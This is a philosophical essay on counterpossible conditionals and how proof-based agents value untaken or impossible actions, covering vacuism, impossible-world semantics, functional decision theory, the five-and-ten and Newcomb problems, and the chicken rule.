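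If an impossible supposition leads to both C and its opposite, people who follow the rule accept whichever consequence comes to mind first and reject the other. Benson-Tilsen's agent similarly records the first value its oracle confirms. On Williamson's account, the agent mistakenly treats one true conditional as if it excluded the others.

Williamson also separates a conditional's truth from its usefulness. On his view, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true because the theorem is a necessary truth. But Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this conditional, since nobody had grounds for it that did not rely on the theorem. A proof-based agent lacks this safeguard because it may act on any conditional it can prove, whatever the proof relies on.

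### What follows for choice

Causal decision theory, as Mullen (2018) states it in *Options for Decision Theory*, weights the utility of each outcome by the agent's confidence that the outcome would occur if it took the action. Suppose that an agent knows it will take the 5 and accepts vacuism. It is then certain that if it took the 10 it would get 0, that it would get 5, and that it would get 10. The formula gives

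$$1 \times 0 + 1 \times 5 + 1 \times 10 = 15,$$

which is more than either bill is worth. The weights add up to 3, so the total is not an average of anything, and listing more payoffs would raise it further.

Conditional probability doesn't make the comparison possible. As Williamson points out, an impossible condition entails every outcome and its opposite, so each would have a conditional probability of 1, but their probabilities must sum to 1. The reasonable conclusion for a vacuist is that the action has no score. That is harmless if the agent has already chosen, but an agent that is still choosing has no score to compare with the 5.

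### Bonanno on keeping every option open

Vacuists answer that an agent is never in this position while choosing. Bonanno gives the most exact version of this answer, which assumes that the agent has not ruled out any of its available actions. This assumption also prevents the conflicts that arose for proof-based agents, because an agent that believed that taking the 10 had two different payoffs would have ruled that action out.

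A card game that Bonanno adapts from Allan Gibbard and Keith DeRose shows the assumption's effect. Pete and Gus each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep his $1,000, or he can play, doubling it if his card is higher and losing it if his card is lower. Pete has the 1 and Gus has the 2. Zack, who sees only Gus's card, is sure that Pete would not play if he knew he would lose, so he writes, "If Pete plays, he will win." Jack sees both cards and writes, "If Pete plays, he will lose." Pete quits, so both notes are true as material conditionals.

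Zack's note resembles a spurious counterfactual because it relies on a belief about what Pete will do. Pete would be foolish to act on the note. In Bonanno's framework he doesn't act on it, because he treats playing as an option still open to him and knows his card is a 1, so he believes he would lose if he played.

After Pete decides to quit, he believes every material conditional about playing, so these conditionals are useless. Bonanno therefore reads "if I were to play, I would lose" as a subjunctive report of what Pete believed before he decided. The framework can give a value to an action the agent has ruled out, but only by using the value from before the agent ruled it out.

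Bonanno also assumes that an agent's beliefs about its surroundings stay the same whichever action it supposes it takes. In Newcomb's problem, this assumption rules out the belief that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box and empty if it takes both. Many causal decision theorists would accept this. But when the prediction is another call to agent(), that belief is provably true, so the framework cannot represent Slepnev's version of the problem.

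### What counts as an option

Perhaps the definition of an option already guarantees that the agent has not ruled it out. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone deciding whether to eat a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" should not count as an option, because supposing that the person eats a blueberry removes the risk of poison from the calculation. J. H. Sobel excludes it by requiring that an agent be certain it can carry out its options. A condition that better suits standard models of choice is that the agent could become certain of the option merely by deciding on it.

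Both conditions are hard to meet for bodily actions, since there is always a small chance that one's arm has stopped working. Several philosophers therefore take the option to be *deciding* to raise one's arm, rather than raising it. Mullen holds that an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make. Schwarz thinks even this is too demanding, because people can doubt whether they have the willpower to make a decision. He proposes "virtual" options, which stand for the available choices without describing them.

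None of this shows that a deliberating agent doesn't know what it will choose. The person in Pruss's example may be certain that they can choose torture over a doughnut and also certain that they won't. On Schwarz's account, an agent can do something if, with different beliefs and desires, it would make a decision that brings that thing about. He notes that an artificial agent can have options in this sense even if its choice can be predicted from its internal structure and inputs. That seems right for an agent whose beliefs are stored separately from its program. But if the beliefs are part of the source code, as they are for agent(), changing them produces a different program.

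### Probabilities for one's own acts

The view therefore needs the further claim that agents cannot foresee a choice while they are making it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent must treat each option as a serious possibility, one that its firm beliefs do not rule out. On the strong thesis, the agent should not assign its options probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn defends something close to the strong thesis, arguing that these probabilities are of no use in deciding.

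Levi asks us to suppose that red wine is worth 8 to an agent and white is worth 5, and that someone offers a bet that pays 10 if the agent chooses red. At a price of 9, red with the bet is worth 8 + 10 − 9 = 9, more than the 8 from red alone. The agent should accept any price below 10. If betting prices measure belief, the agent is certain that it will choose red, and by the weak thesis white is no longer an option. The same reasoning removes every option worse than the best. A theory of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out, so Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not have probabilities for its own choices.

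The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that buying the bet as part of a package with red doesn't show what the agent would pay for the bet on its own. Levi replied that betting on an act "on its own" makes sense only when the agent doesn't control the act, in which case the agent isn't deliberating.

In any case, the prices clearly measure something besides belief. If a bet pays 10 when the agent chooses white, the agent should pay up to 7 for it, since white with the bet would be worth 5 + 10 − 7 = 8, the same as red. Prices of 10 and 7 would mean probabilities of 1 and 0.7 for two choices that exclude each other. The philosopher James Joyce draws the natural conclusion in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce also argues that beliefs about one's own acts are essential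 to agency, although they do not help to justify the acts.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds that a ban on assigning probabilities to the options one is choosing between would also rule out probabilities for other events. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. People also seem able to compare the probabilities of their options while they are still choosing. For example, a diner can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

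Some of the dispute may be verbal. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that the ban holds if "credence" means a disposition to bet, but that the model can easily be extended so that the ban fails. Hájek seems to me to have the better case about ordinary beliefs, but the dispute matters little for impossible branches. An agent that gives white wine a probability of 0.3 can calculate *E(U | white)*. It cannot do so if the probability is zero, which Levi's weak thesis allows. Levi counts some probability-zero events as serious possibilities, such as an endless run of fair coin tosses in which the share of heads never settles at one half. Keeping an option open in his sense therefore does not guarantee that it has a value.

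### The value an action would in fact have had

Even if every option is open beforehand, one can ask afterwards whether the agent chose well. Andrew Bacon argues that decision theory needs a notion of an action's actual value, which is roughly how good its results would have been if the agent had taken it. Maximizing expected value should then mean maximizing the expectation of actual value. Bacon shows that Stalnaker's decision theory fits this description and that Jeffrey's evidential theory does not.

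A lottery ticket shows the difficulty for Jeffrey's theory. Let *w* be a world where an agent does not buy the ticket, and let *V* be the actual value of buying in *w*. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in *w* or in a world where it buys the ticket and gains 100. Conditional on buying, its expected utility is 100. If this is also the expectation of buying's actual value, then

$$100 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times V,$$

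so *V* is 100. But if the agent replaces the winning world with one where it buys and loses 1, the same calculation makes *V* equal to −1. The world *w* has not changed, so no single fact about it can be what both calculations average.

This suggests that choice requires subjunctive conditionals. If an action is not taken, every material conditional about its value is true, whereas the subjunctive "if the agent had bought the ticket, it would have gained 100" can be true while those giving other amounts are false. The same point raises a problem for Bonanno's account, in which conditionals about untaken actions only restate the agent's earlier beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, as Bob's were about the taps.

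The Lewis–Stalnaker semantics makes every value correct for an impossible action, so agent() returning 10 has no single actual value. That is hard to accept, because an agent that takes the 5 seems to have lost five dollars. A vacuist can reply that the criticism belongs to the designer, who could have written a different program, and that in the possible world with that program the payoff is 10. This may be the vacuist's best reply, but it gives the program no way to choose.

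### An agent that can predict itself

Hájek imagines someone who knows a great deal about an agent's options, desires and habits, forms probabilities for what that agent will do, and then discovers that he is that agent. He thinks it would be odd if the probabilities then vanished. Similarly, a program can analyze source code and then discover that the code is its own, and by then it may have proved something about the code.

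An agent can also find out what it will do without running its own code. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out that an agent that knows the relevant facts and knows that it maximizes utility can infer its choice whenever no two options tie. Ruling out such self-knowledge would conflict with game theorists' common assumption that all the players know that they are all rational, because a player that knows this can work out that it will not make certain moves.

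One might say that an agent who has predicted its action still has to decide on it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes neuroscientists who implant a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts and tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He can predict the walk without having decided on it. When he decides for himself, he also has a view about what he will do, but he bases it on his reasons for acting and not on evidence. This distinction is convincing for the volunteer, but it is less clear what it would mean for agent(), since a proof about the program's output describes the same steps the program takes to reach it.

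The more direct reply is that the agent must not know in advance what it will choose. Some programs cannot be shown a correct prediction of their output, because they read the prediction and then return a different number. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, proposes the related thesis that one cannot always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information and no randomness. The chicken rule similarly prevents an agent from proving which action it will take. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests instead that the agent imagine not knowing some of what it knows and evaluate its options from that state.

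If an agent reasons step by step, what it will do must not be provable from its axioms, even by a proof it hasn't found. Benson-Tilsen's agent never asks its oracle whether it takes the 5, yet it still acts on a spurious conditional that depends on the answer. Bonanno's agent avoids this because it believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so any hidden proof that it will not take the 10 would violate his assumption.

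It is also unclear which facts the agent should erase. Erasing facts about its own code gives the right values in the five-and-ten problem but, like the placeholder fix that Benson-Tilsen considered, can hide the link between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem. If the agent keeps those facts, it may be able to prove what it will do. The values it compares depend on which facts it erases, so defenders of this reply still need a rule for valuing actions that the full set of facts rules out.

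## The view that some claims about impossible cases are true and others false

If agent() provably returns 5, non-vacuists can still hold that "if agent() were to return 10, world() would return 10" is true and that "if agent() were to return 10, world() would return 0" is false. On this view, taking the 10 has a value of 10, whether or not the agent takes it.

An agent can choose this way only if, for each action, exactly one sentence of the form "if I were to do *a*, the utility would be *u*" is true. If two are true for the same action, the agent faces the same conflict as under vacuism, and if none is, it has no utility to compare. The true sentence about the action it takes must also give the utility it actually gets. Finally, the agent must be able to work out before acting which sentences are true, which has proved the hardest requirement to meet.

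### Worlds where impossible things happen

The usual way to make some counterpossibles false is to add impossible worlds to Stalnaker and Lewis's account. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, keeps their rule that a conditional is true when its consequent holds in the most similar worlds where its antecedent holds, but allows those worlds to be impossible. In one impossible world, Hobbes squares the circle in secret and almost everything outside geometry stays the same. In another, the "explosion" world, every sentence is true, including "Hobbes squared the circle" and "sick children in South America were overjoyed". The first world is far more like ours, so it is true that the children would not have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, and false that they would have been overjoyed.

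Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* states the rule more exactly: "If A were so, C would be so" is true when some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true but C is not.

Nolan puts no limit on what an impossible world may contain. Every impossible proposition is true in some impossible world. "A and B" can be true in an impossible world where neither A nor B is, and a sentence can be both true and false there, or neither. Possible worlds still obey classical logic, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible world where its premises are. A classical logician can therefore accept the theory without giving up any rule about "and", "or" or "not".

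Nolan also tentatively suggests the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which holds that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Under this condition, ordinary conditionals keep their usual truth values. "If I had no legs, I could not walk" stays true because worlds where walking is a kind of mathematical operation are too far away to matter. But Nolan doubts that people always follow the condition. It may seem true that if the best experts adopted a non-classical logic and it led them to one breakthrough after another, that logic would turn out to be correct. But if classical logic is in fact correct, it is correct in every possible world, so the experts are mistaken in the closest possible world with those breakthroughs. The condition therefore makes the conditional false, and Nolan is not sure that it is false.

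On this theory, no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. So if the agent does *a*, and "if I were to do *a*, the utility would be *u*" is true, then the utility is *u*. Material conditionals already gave Slepnev's agent that guarantee, so any improvement has to come from how the theory values the actions the agent doesn't take. But the theory does not ensure that each of these actions has a single value. In the closest world where the agent takes the 10, the payoff might be both 0 and 10, or "the payoff is 10" might be neither true nor false.

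### A true and a false counterpossible in computability theory

Williamson can attribute intuitions about the Hobbes example to a misleading rule of thumb, so non-vacuists want evidence that does not rest on intuition. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for it in computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve.

The validity problem is to tell, for any sentence of predicate logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. The halting problem is to tell whether a program will ever stop on a given input, and the problem of arithmetical truth is to tell whether a sentence about the natural numbers is true. No algorithm can solve any of these problems, but they are not equally hard. Jenny compares two conditionals:

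- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem. (True.)
- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also decide arithmetical truth. (False.)

Mathematicians prove such results with oracle machines, imaginary computers that can look up the answer to any instance of one chosen problem. A machine with an oracle for the validity problem can solve the halting problem but cannot decide arithmetical truth.

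Jenny argues that both conditionals have an impossible antecedent. Algorithms, like numbers, are abstract objects, so if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there could not have been one. This impossibility does not depend on technology or the laws of physics.

Textbooks introduce this part of the subject with conditionals of the same kind. Problem A is "reducible" to problem B if a solution to B would also solve A. If vacuism is right, every problem is reducible to every unsolvable one, because any conditional with an impossible antecedent is true. Reducibility would then only separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones, which computability theory can already do. Jenny thinks philosophers should give up vacuism rather than conclude that an established science has no subject of its own.

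A vacuist can reply that the textbook conditionals are shorthand for something else, and Jenny considers seven versions of this reply. The textbook conditionals cannot be material conditionals, or claims that such a conditional holds necessarily, because adding to the antecedent can make them false. For example, it is true that if the validity problem were solvable, the halting problem would be solvable and arithmetical truth would not, but it is false that if the validity problem *and arithmetical truth* were both solvable, arithmetical truth would not be. The conditionals also cannot be about imaginary computers that do each step in half the time of the one before, and so finish infinitely many steps in two minutes. If the laws of nature allowed such a machine for one problem, they would presumably allow it for certain others, including some not reducible to the first.

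The reply that seems hardest to answer is that the conditionals are about information. On this reading, the true conditional means that some algorithm could solve the halting problem if we gave it all the answers to the validity problem. Having those answers is possible, and Jenny agrees that this reading picks out the right pairs of problems. But he points out that Hartley Rogers, in his standard textbook, first explains reducibility with a counterfactual and then uses that understanding to test technical definitions, rejecting one because it leaves out pairs that ought to count. This is good evidence that mathematicians understand these counterpossibles and can tell which are true. It is weaker evidence that the science requires them, since the oracle definition supports the same theorems.

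Jenny's version of the similar-worlds account uses computability theory to order worlds, so nobody has to judge their similarity by intuition. Computability theorists group problems by difficulty into classes called Turing degrees, and Jenny uses certain sets of these classes as worlds. The set that represents the actual world contains only the class of problems that algorithms can really solve, and worlds where more problems are solvable are further away. In the closest world where the validity problem is solvable, the halting problem is also solvable, but the problem of deciding arithmetical truth is not. Jenny's worlds contain no contradictions, so a conditional with a contradictory antecedent is still trivially true.

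### How much depends on the ordering

An agent would need an equally clear ordering for its own actions, and Jenny's doesn't cover them. His worlds differ in which problems are solvable, but the agent needs to know what would follow if one particular program returned a different number.

In Nolan's theory, there are different impossible worlds where agent() returns 10 and world() returns 10, 0, or a million. Logic excludes none of them, so what would happen if agent() returned 10 depends on which is closest to the actual world. The closest looks easy to identify in the five-and-ten problem, because the world with a payoff of 10 breaks only the connection between agent()'s code and its output, while the others also break the rule in the text of world().

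Newcomb's problem is harder because Nolan's theory allows either of two impossible worlds to count as closer to the actual one. Suppose that agent() in fact takes both boxes and that yesterday's prediction was another call to agent(). In a "split" world, the agent's own call returns "one box" but the predictor's call still returns "both boxes", so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets 0. The past is unchanged, but the same program gives two different outputs. In a "uniform" world, both calls return "one box" and the agent gets 1,000,000. This keeps the program consistent but changes the past. Someone who cares most about matching history will consider the split world closer and take both boxes, while someone who cares most about how programs behave will consider the uniform world closer and take one. An agent therefore has to settle much of the dispute between decision theories before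 it can use Nolan's theory to decide.

The lack of limits also makes it harder to reason under an impossible supposition. On Stalnaker and Lewis's account, if B and C would both be true if A were, so would anything that follows from B and C together. Nolan gives a counterexample with impossible worlds. If the only two facts were that a red rose exists and that a red apple exists, both would exist, but it would not be a fact that some flower is the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) points out that when A cannot be true without B, it also no longer follows that B would be true if A were, although Williamson wanted to keep that link.

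Nolan expects such failures to be unusual, because the closest impossible worlds are mostly orderly. If it is true that he would be rich if he proved that π is a fraction, he can safely conclude that he would also own more than five dollars if he proved it. Nolan also explains proofs by contradiction without relying on counterpossibles. Each step of a good proof is obviously valid, whereas a leap to "the moon is made of green cheese" is not. This seems a fair answer to Williamson's argument from the largest prime. But it helps people more than programs, because a program can only follow its algorithm, and Nolan says that whether to draw one everyday inference between conditionals is a matter of judgement, not of algorithm.

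One could restrict the impossible worlds, for instance to models of Peano arithmetic, but any particular restriction is hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument that if one world can break a rule of logic, there seems to be no reason why another could not break any other rule. People also seem able to reason about what would happen if almost any rule failed.

Several philosophers require every world to contain each sentence or its negation. Bjerring argues that this requirement gives wrong results, because many interesting suppositions are about logics that leave some sentences undecided, such as intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" for every A. Bjerring prefers worlds that obey some non-classical logic, so that whatever follows in that logic from a world's truths is also true there. This works well for someone who asks what would be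 true if a different logic were correct. But an agent that imagines taking the 10 is not asking about a different logic, so it is unclear which logic its impossible worlds should obey.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory because they thought that evidential and causal decision theory each give bad advice in some well-known cases. An agent that follows the theory asks what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, represents the algorithm as a mathematical function δ, which scores the options and selects the one with the highest score. The value of an option *a* is then

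$$FDT(a) = \sum_s P(s \parallel \delta \text{ selects } a)\,V(a,s).$$

Here *P(s ∥ X)* is the probability the agent gives to state *s* supposing X were true, and *V* is utility. Causal decision theory uses a formula of the same form, but supposes only that the agent *does a*.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on how the agent's algorithm behaves. If the algorithm selected one box, the million would very likely be there, so functional decision theory recommends one box, treating the uniform world as the relevant one. In another case, Death tells someone in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow, and he works from a book that lists in advance where each person will die. They can stay and have a peaceful evening, or flee to Aleppo and spend the night travelling. Causal decision theory gives no stable advice, because the more likely they are to stay, the better it looks to flee,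 and the more likely they are to flee, the better it looks to stay. Functional decision theory recommends staying, since the book would very likely have listed whichever city the algorithm selected.

Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in the case where a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Under evidential decision theory, a person should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Under functional decision theory, they may smoke, because whether they were born with the lesion does not depend on what their algorithm selects.

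What a function selects is a mathematical fact. If δ selects both boxes, "δ selects one box" is impossible, so the formula requires the probability of a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares described the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, argues that most agents can avoid the problem. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" can pick out different functions in different worlds, just as "the winner of the race" can pick out different runners. Although the function δ could not have had a different output, the agent could have run a different function. On this reading, called *de dicto*, it is possible for the agent's decision algorithm to have had a different output. Kocurek thinks this reading arguably still supports functional decision theory's advice in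 all three cases. The reading also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

Counterpossibles arise again if the agent is certain which function it runs and would stay certain even while supposing that its algorithm selected something else. A program that has read its own source code may have this certainty. Kocurek notes that such certainty violates the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. The agent runs a different function in some possible worlds, and under the condition those worlds are closer than any in which δ has a different output.

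For agents like this, Kocurek suggests reinterpreting words instead of adding impossible worlds. The agent considers other meanings for the terms in its supposition, keeps those on which the antecedent is true in some world, and checks whether the consequent is true there too. For a simple language of conditionals, this produces the same logic as impossible worlds. Kocurek also uses this approach to answer Schwarz, who worried that on a contradictory supposition "A" and "not A" would each have probability 1, although their probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" may have changed its meaning while the theorist's has not. The rules of probability still hold when stated with the theorist's "not".

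Kocurek concedes that context must determine which reinterpretations are reasonable, so the choice between the split world and the uniform world returns as a choice between meanings. He also mentions that artificial agents might learn which orderings of worlds earn them the most utility in a range of typical situations. This seems promising for the five-and-ten problem, because an agent whose ordering leads it to take the 5 earns less than one whose ordering leads it to take the 10. This difference shows up in training even though neither agent observes the result of the action it rejects. But an ordering that earned high utility in training could still give poor results with a new kind of predictor.

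### A graph and a proof search

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) tries to turn this kind of supposition into an exact procedure. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, with the same payoffs as in FairBot's game. A causal decision theorist can draw a graph with a separate node for each player's action, cut any arrows into the agent's own node, and set that node to "cooperate" or "defect". If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. The agent therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

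Soares and Fallenstein's graph has an extra node for the algorithm, with arrows to both players' actions. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while "defect" gives 1. A similar graph can represent an opponent that matches the agent's action 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, compared with 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent still cooperates.

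These calculations are simple once someone has drawn the graph, but nobody had a general method for drawing it. The method would have to detect when two physical processes run the same algorithm, even if one is in a different programming language or has been deliberately disguised, and when an opponent matches the agent only some of the time. Even with every copy marked, other programs may behave in ways that correlate with the agent's behaviour though they never refer to it, such as a player that relies on a rough model of the agent. Updating their nodes correctly would require an account of how changing one logical fact affects another, which a theory of counterpossibles was supposed to provide.

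The proof search uses no graph. It treats the environment as a program E() and the agent as a program A(). Going through the possible outcomes from best to worst, it checks every action *a* for each outcome *o* and returns the first action for which PA proves "if A() = *a*, then E() = *o*". This requires a halting oracle, so it defines the best action but is not a practical program. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the search finds no proof that either action earns 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, so the agent cooperates. Nobody has to locate the copy beforehand, because the proof covers every place where the agent's algorithm affects the environment.

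The search can also go wrong when it evaluates another program, even one that makes no decisions. Suppose the possible outputs of a program A are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and A always returns Low. PA proves that A does not return Med, and therefore proves another spurious counterfactual, "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the search considers Med before High, it reports that Med is the best action.

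The order of the search keeps it from choosing wrongly when it evaluates itself. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for an action that provably yields 10. The text of world() shows that taking the 5 yields 5, so a proof that taking the 5 yields 10 would also show that the agent does not take the 5. But the agent would take the 5 if it found that proof, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, there is no such proof, and the agent takes the 10. The agent in Benson-Tilsen's model lacked this safeguard because it looked for a value for each action separately.

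Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of the best available action for any agent, so they found the mistake about Med troubling even though the search does well when applied to itself. The search also fails if PA is too weak to prove an action's outcome, which may happen when other agents are searching for proofs about this one. If the environment involves chance, there may be no single outcome to prove. The agent would then need an expected utility conditional on A() = *a*, but that condition has probability zero for any action the agent doesn't take.

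### Replacing the agent's program

A designer can avoid counterpossibles by having the agent imagine a different program in its place, much as in the placeholder fix that Benson-Tilsen considered. Instead of a fixed world(), the agent reasons about a world that takes a program *f* as its input:

```
world(f):
    if f() = 10, return 10
    if f() = 5, return 5
```

To evaluate taking the 10, the agent alters a copy of its own code so that the copy always returns 10 here, then works out what world() returns for that copy. It evaluates taking the 5 the same way. The altered copy does return 10, so the calculation has no false antecedent, and PA cannot prove both that the payoff is 10 and that it is 0. Löb's theorem is not a problem either, because the copy's output does not depend on what anyone proves about it. In Kocurek's terms, the agent supposes that it runs a different algorithm, which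 is possible, rather than that its actual algorithm has a different output.

The drawback is that the designer has to decide where in the world to replace the program. If the prediction in Newcomb's problem is another call to agent(), the designer can replace the program in that call too, so the agent takes one box. If the designer replaces only the program that makes the choice, the contents of the opaque box stay the same, and the agent takes both boxes. Similarly, the agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma if it replaces its own program but not its copy's. A search for identical code would find some copies, but it would miss a predictor that runs different code with provably the same output, a problem the placeholder fix also had.

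Even a perfect search for copies would not be enough when others can read the agent's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent might cooperate with programs like FairBot, which cooperate only if they can prove the other player will, but defect against programs that cooperate with everyone. The agent evaluates cooperation by imagining itself replaced with a program that always cooperates. The opponent would defect against that program, leaving it with 0, while a program that always defects would get 1. The agent therefore defects, although it could have got 2 by cooperating the way FairBot does.

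### Acts that the past and the laws exclude

Some acts are consistent with logic but not with the past and the laws of nature taken together. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a bet from Arif Ahmed in which an agent who is certain that determinism is true must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together determine that she will keep it down.

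| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | +10 | −1 |
| Keep it down | +1 | −10 |

Whether P is true or false, raising her arm yields 9 more than keeping it down. She cannot affect the past or the laws, so under the usual form of causal decision theory, she should raise it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses 1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins 1. The payoffs of 10 and −10 would require a break in the laws or a different past. The usual calculation includes them because, on Lewis's account, the closest world where she acts differently has nearly the same past as ours and then departs from our laws in a small "miracle".

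Kment proposes that an agent should hold fixed the facts her decision cannot affect and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. To evaluate raising her arm, she assumes that the past and the laws allow it. Since she is a determinist, she concludes that they require it, so P is false and the act is worth −1. By the same reasoning, keeping her arm down is worth 1, so she keeps it down. She never has to consider what would happen if she did something that the past and the laws rule out.

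This rule agrees with evidential decision theory for someone certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and with causal decision theory for someone certain that they don't. For someone unsure, it gives a weighted average of the two. Kment therefore advises a convinced determinist to take one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas Sandgren and Williamson advise her to take both. But the rule doesn't give every option a defined value. A convinced determinist must give "the past and the laws allow me to raise my arm" the same probability as "I will raise my arm". If she is certain that she won't raise it, Kment's assumption has probability zero, and the value of raising it is again 0/0.

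### Impossible options in moral dilemmas

Whether an act is right can also depend on impossible options. A moral dilemma, in the strict sense, is a situation where everything a person can do is wrong. For example, someone may have made solemn promises to two people but be able to keep only one. On some moral theories, breaking either promise is wrong.

Philosophers often try to "consequentialize" such theories, which means reaching the same verdicts by ranking acts by value. If the right act is the best one available, a dilemma seems impossible, because one of the two acts must be at least as good as the other. Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that an impossible option can rank above every possible one. In the example, keeping both promises would be better than keeping only one. If an act is wrong whenever some option ranks above it, even an impossible one, then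 keeping either promise alone is wrong, as the original theory held.

A ranking of this kind must exclude some impossible options. If it included curing every disease by squaring the circle, that option would outrank the best available act in every situation, and everything anyone did would be wrong. The ranking also doesn't help the person with two promises choose which one to keep, since they cannot take the top option.

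## The view that an action proved impossible should count as the best

Talbot ranks some impossible options above every possible one to explain why a person who can keep only one of two promises does wrong whichever one they keep. A proof-based agent can use a similar ranking to choose well. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it, as though it were worth more than any real payoff. The action may be terrible, but an agent with a sound proof system never has to follow the rule, because no such proof exists. The spurious values don't arise without such a proof either.

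### An agent that acts against its own proofs

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* adds the rule to an agent that, like Benson-Tilsen's, can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence. As before, *A* is the number that agent() returns and *U* is the number that world() returns. The agent works in three steps:

1. For each action *a*, it asks whether PA proves "A ≠ *a*". If so, it returns *a* immediately.
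2. For each action *a*, it looks for a number *u* such that PA proves "if A = *a*, then U = *u*". If some action has no such number, it gives up.
3. It returns the action with the highest *u*.

(Slepnev's instruction for an agent that fails at step 2 is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".) In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking the opaque box and action 2 is taking both:

```
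world():
    box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    if agent() = 1, return box2
    if agent() = 2, return box1 + box2
```

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that the agent takes one box. Lemma 1 is that PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000". Both follow from the text of world(), regardless of the code of agent(). Lemma 2 is that PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved "if A = 1, then U = 42". The agent can't get both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that A is not 1. The agent would then return 1 at step 1, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound.

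The agent therefore gets past step 1, finds exactly one payoff for each action, and takes one box because 1,000,000 is more than 1,000. Taking both boxes is impossible for this agent, yet that action still has a single sensible value. The same proof works in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of the agent.

The argument relies on PA being sound, not just consistent. Slepnev first wrote that an agent acting at step 1 would make PA inconsistent, and a reader called Misha corrected this. If the agent returns 1 after PA has proved that it won't, PA has proved a falsehood, but not necessarily a contradiction.

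Nesov devised the chicken rule and, in a comment under Slepnev's post, dates it to April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It filled a gap in Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), which argued that the consequences of untaken actions normally look consistent to an agent. If the agent proved two payoffs for one action, it could prove that the action leads to a contradiction, which "normally can't happen". The rule ensures that it never happens, provided the proof system is sound.

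### Worlds in which the agent takes the other action

Nesov compares the rule to the standard argument that no program can predict whether any given program will stop. If such a predictor existed, another program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. Slepnev's agent likewise does the opposite of what PA proves about its action, so PA proves nothing false about the agent's choice, but it also can't prove which action the agent takes.

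PA can still prove what follows *if* the agent takes an action, which is all the agent needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, PA may be able to prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" without being able to prove "I cooperate." Nesov suggests that a good candidate for what it means to control an event is being able to predict it given one's own choice, but not outright.

The agent can't prove that it will take one box, because the argument relies on Lemma 2, which is about sentences that PA does *not* prove. Proving that PA leaves any sentence unproved would also prove that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. Slepnev can complete the argument because he assumes, from outside PA, that PA is sound.

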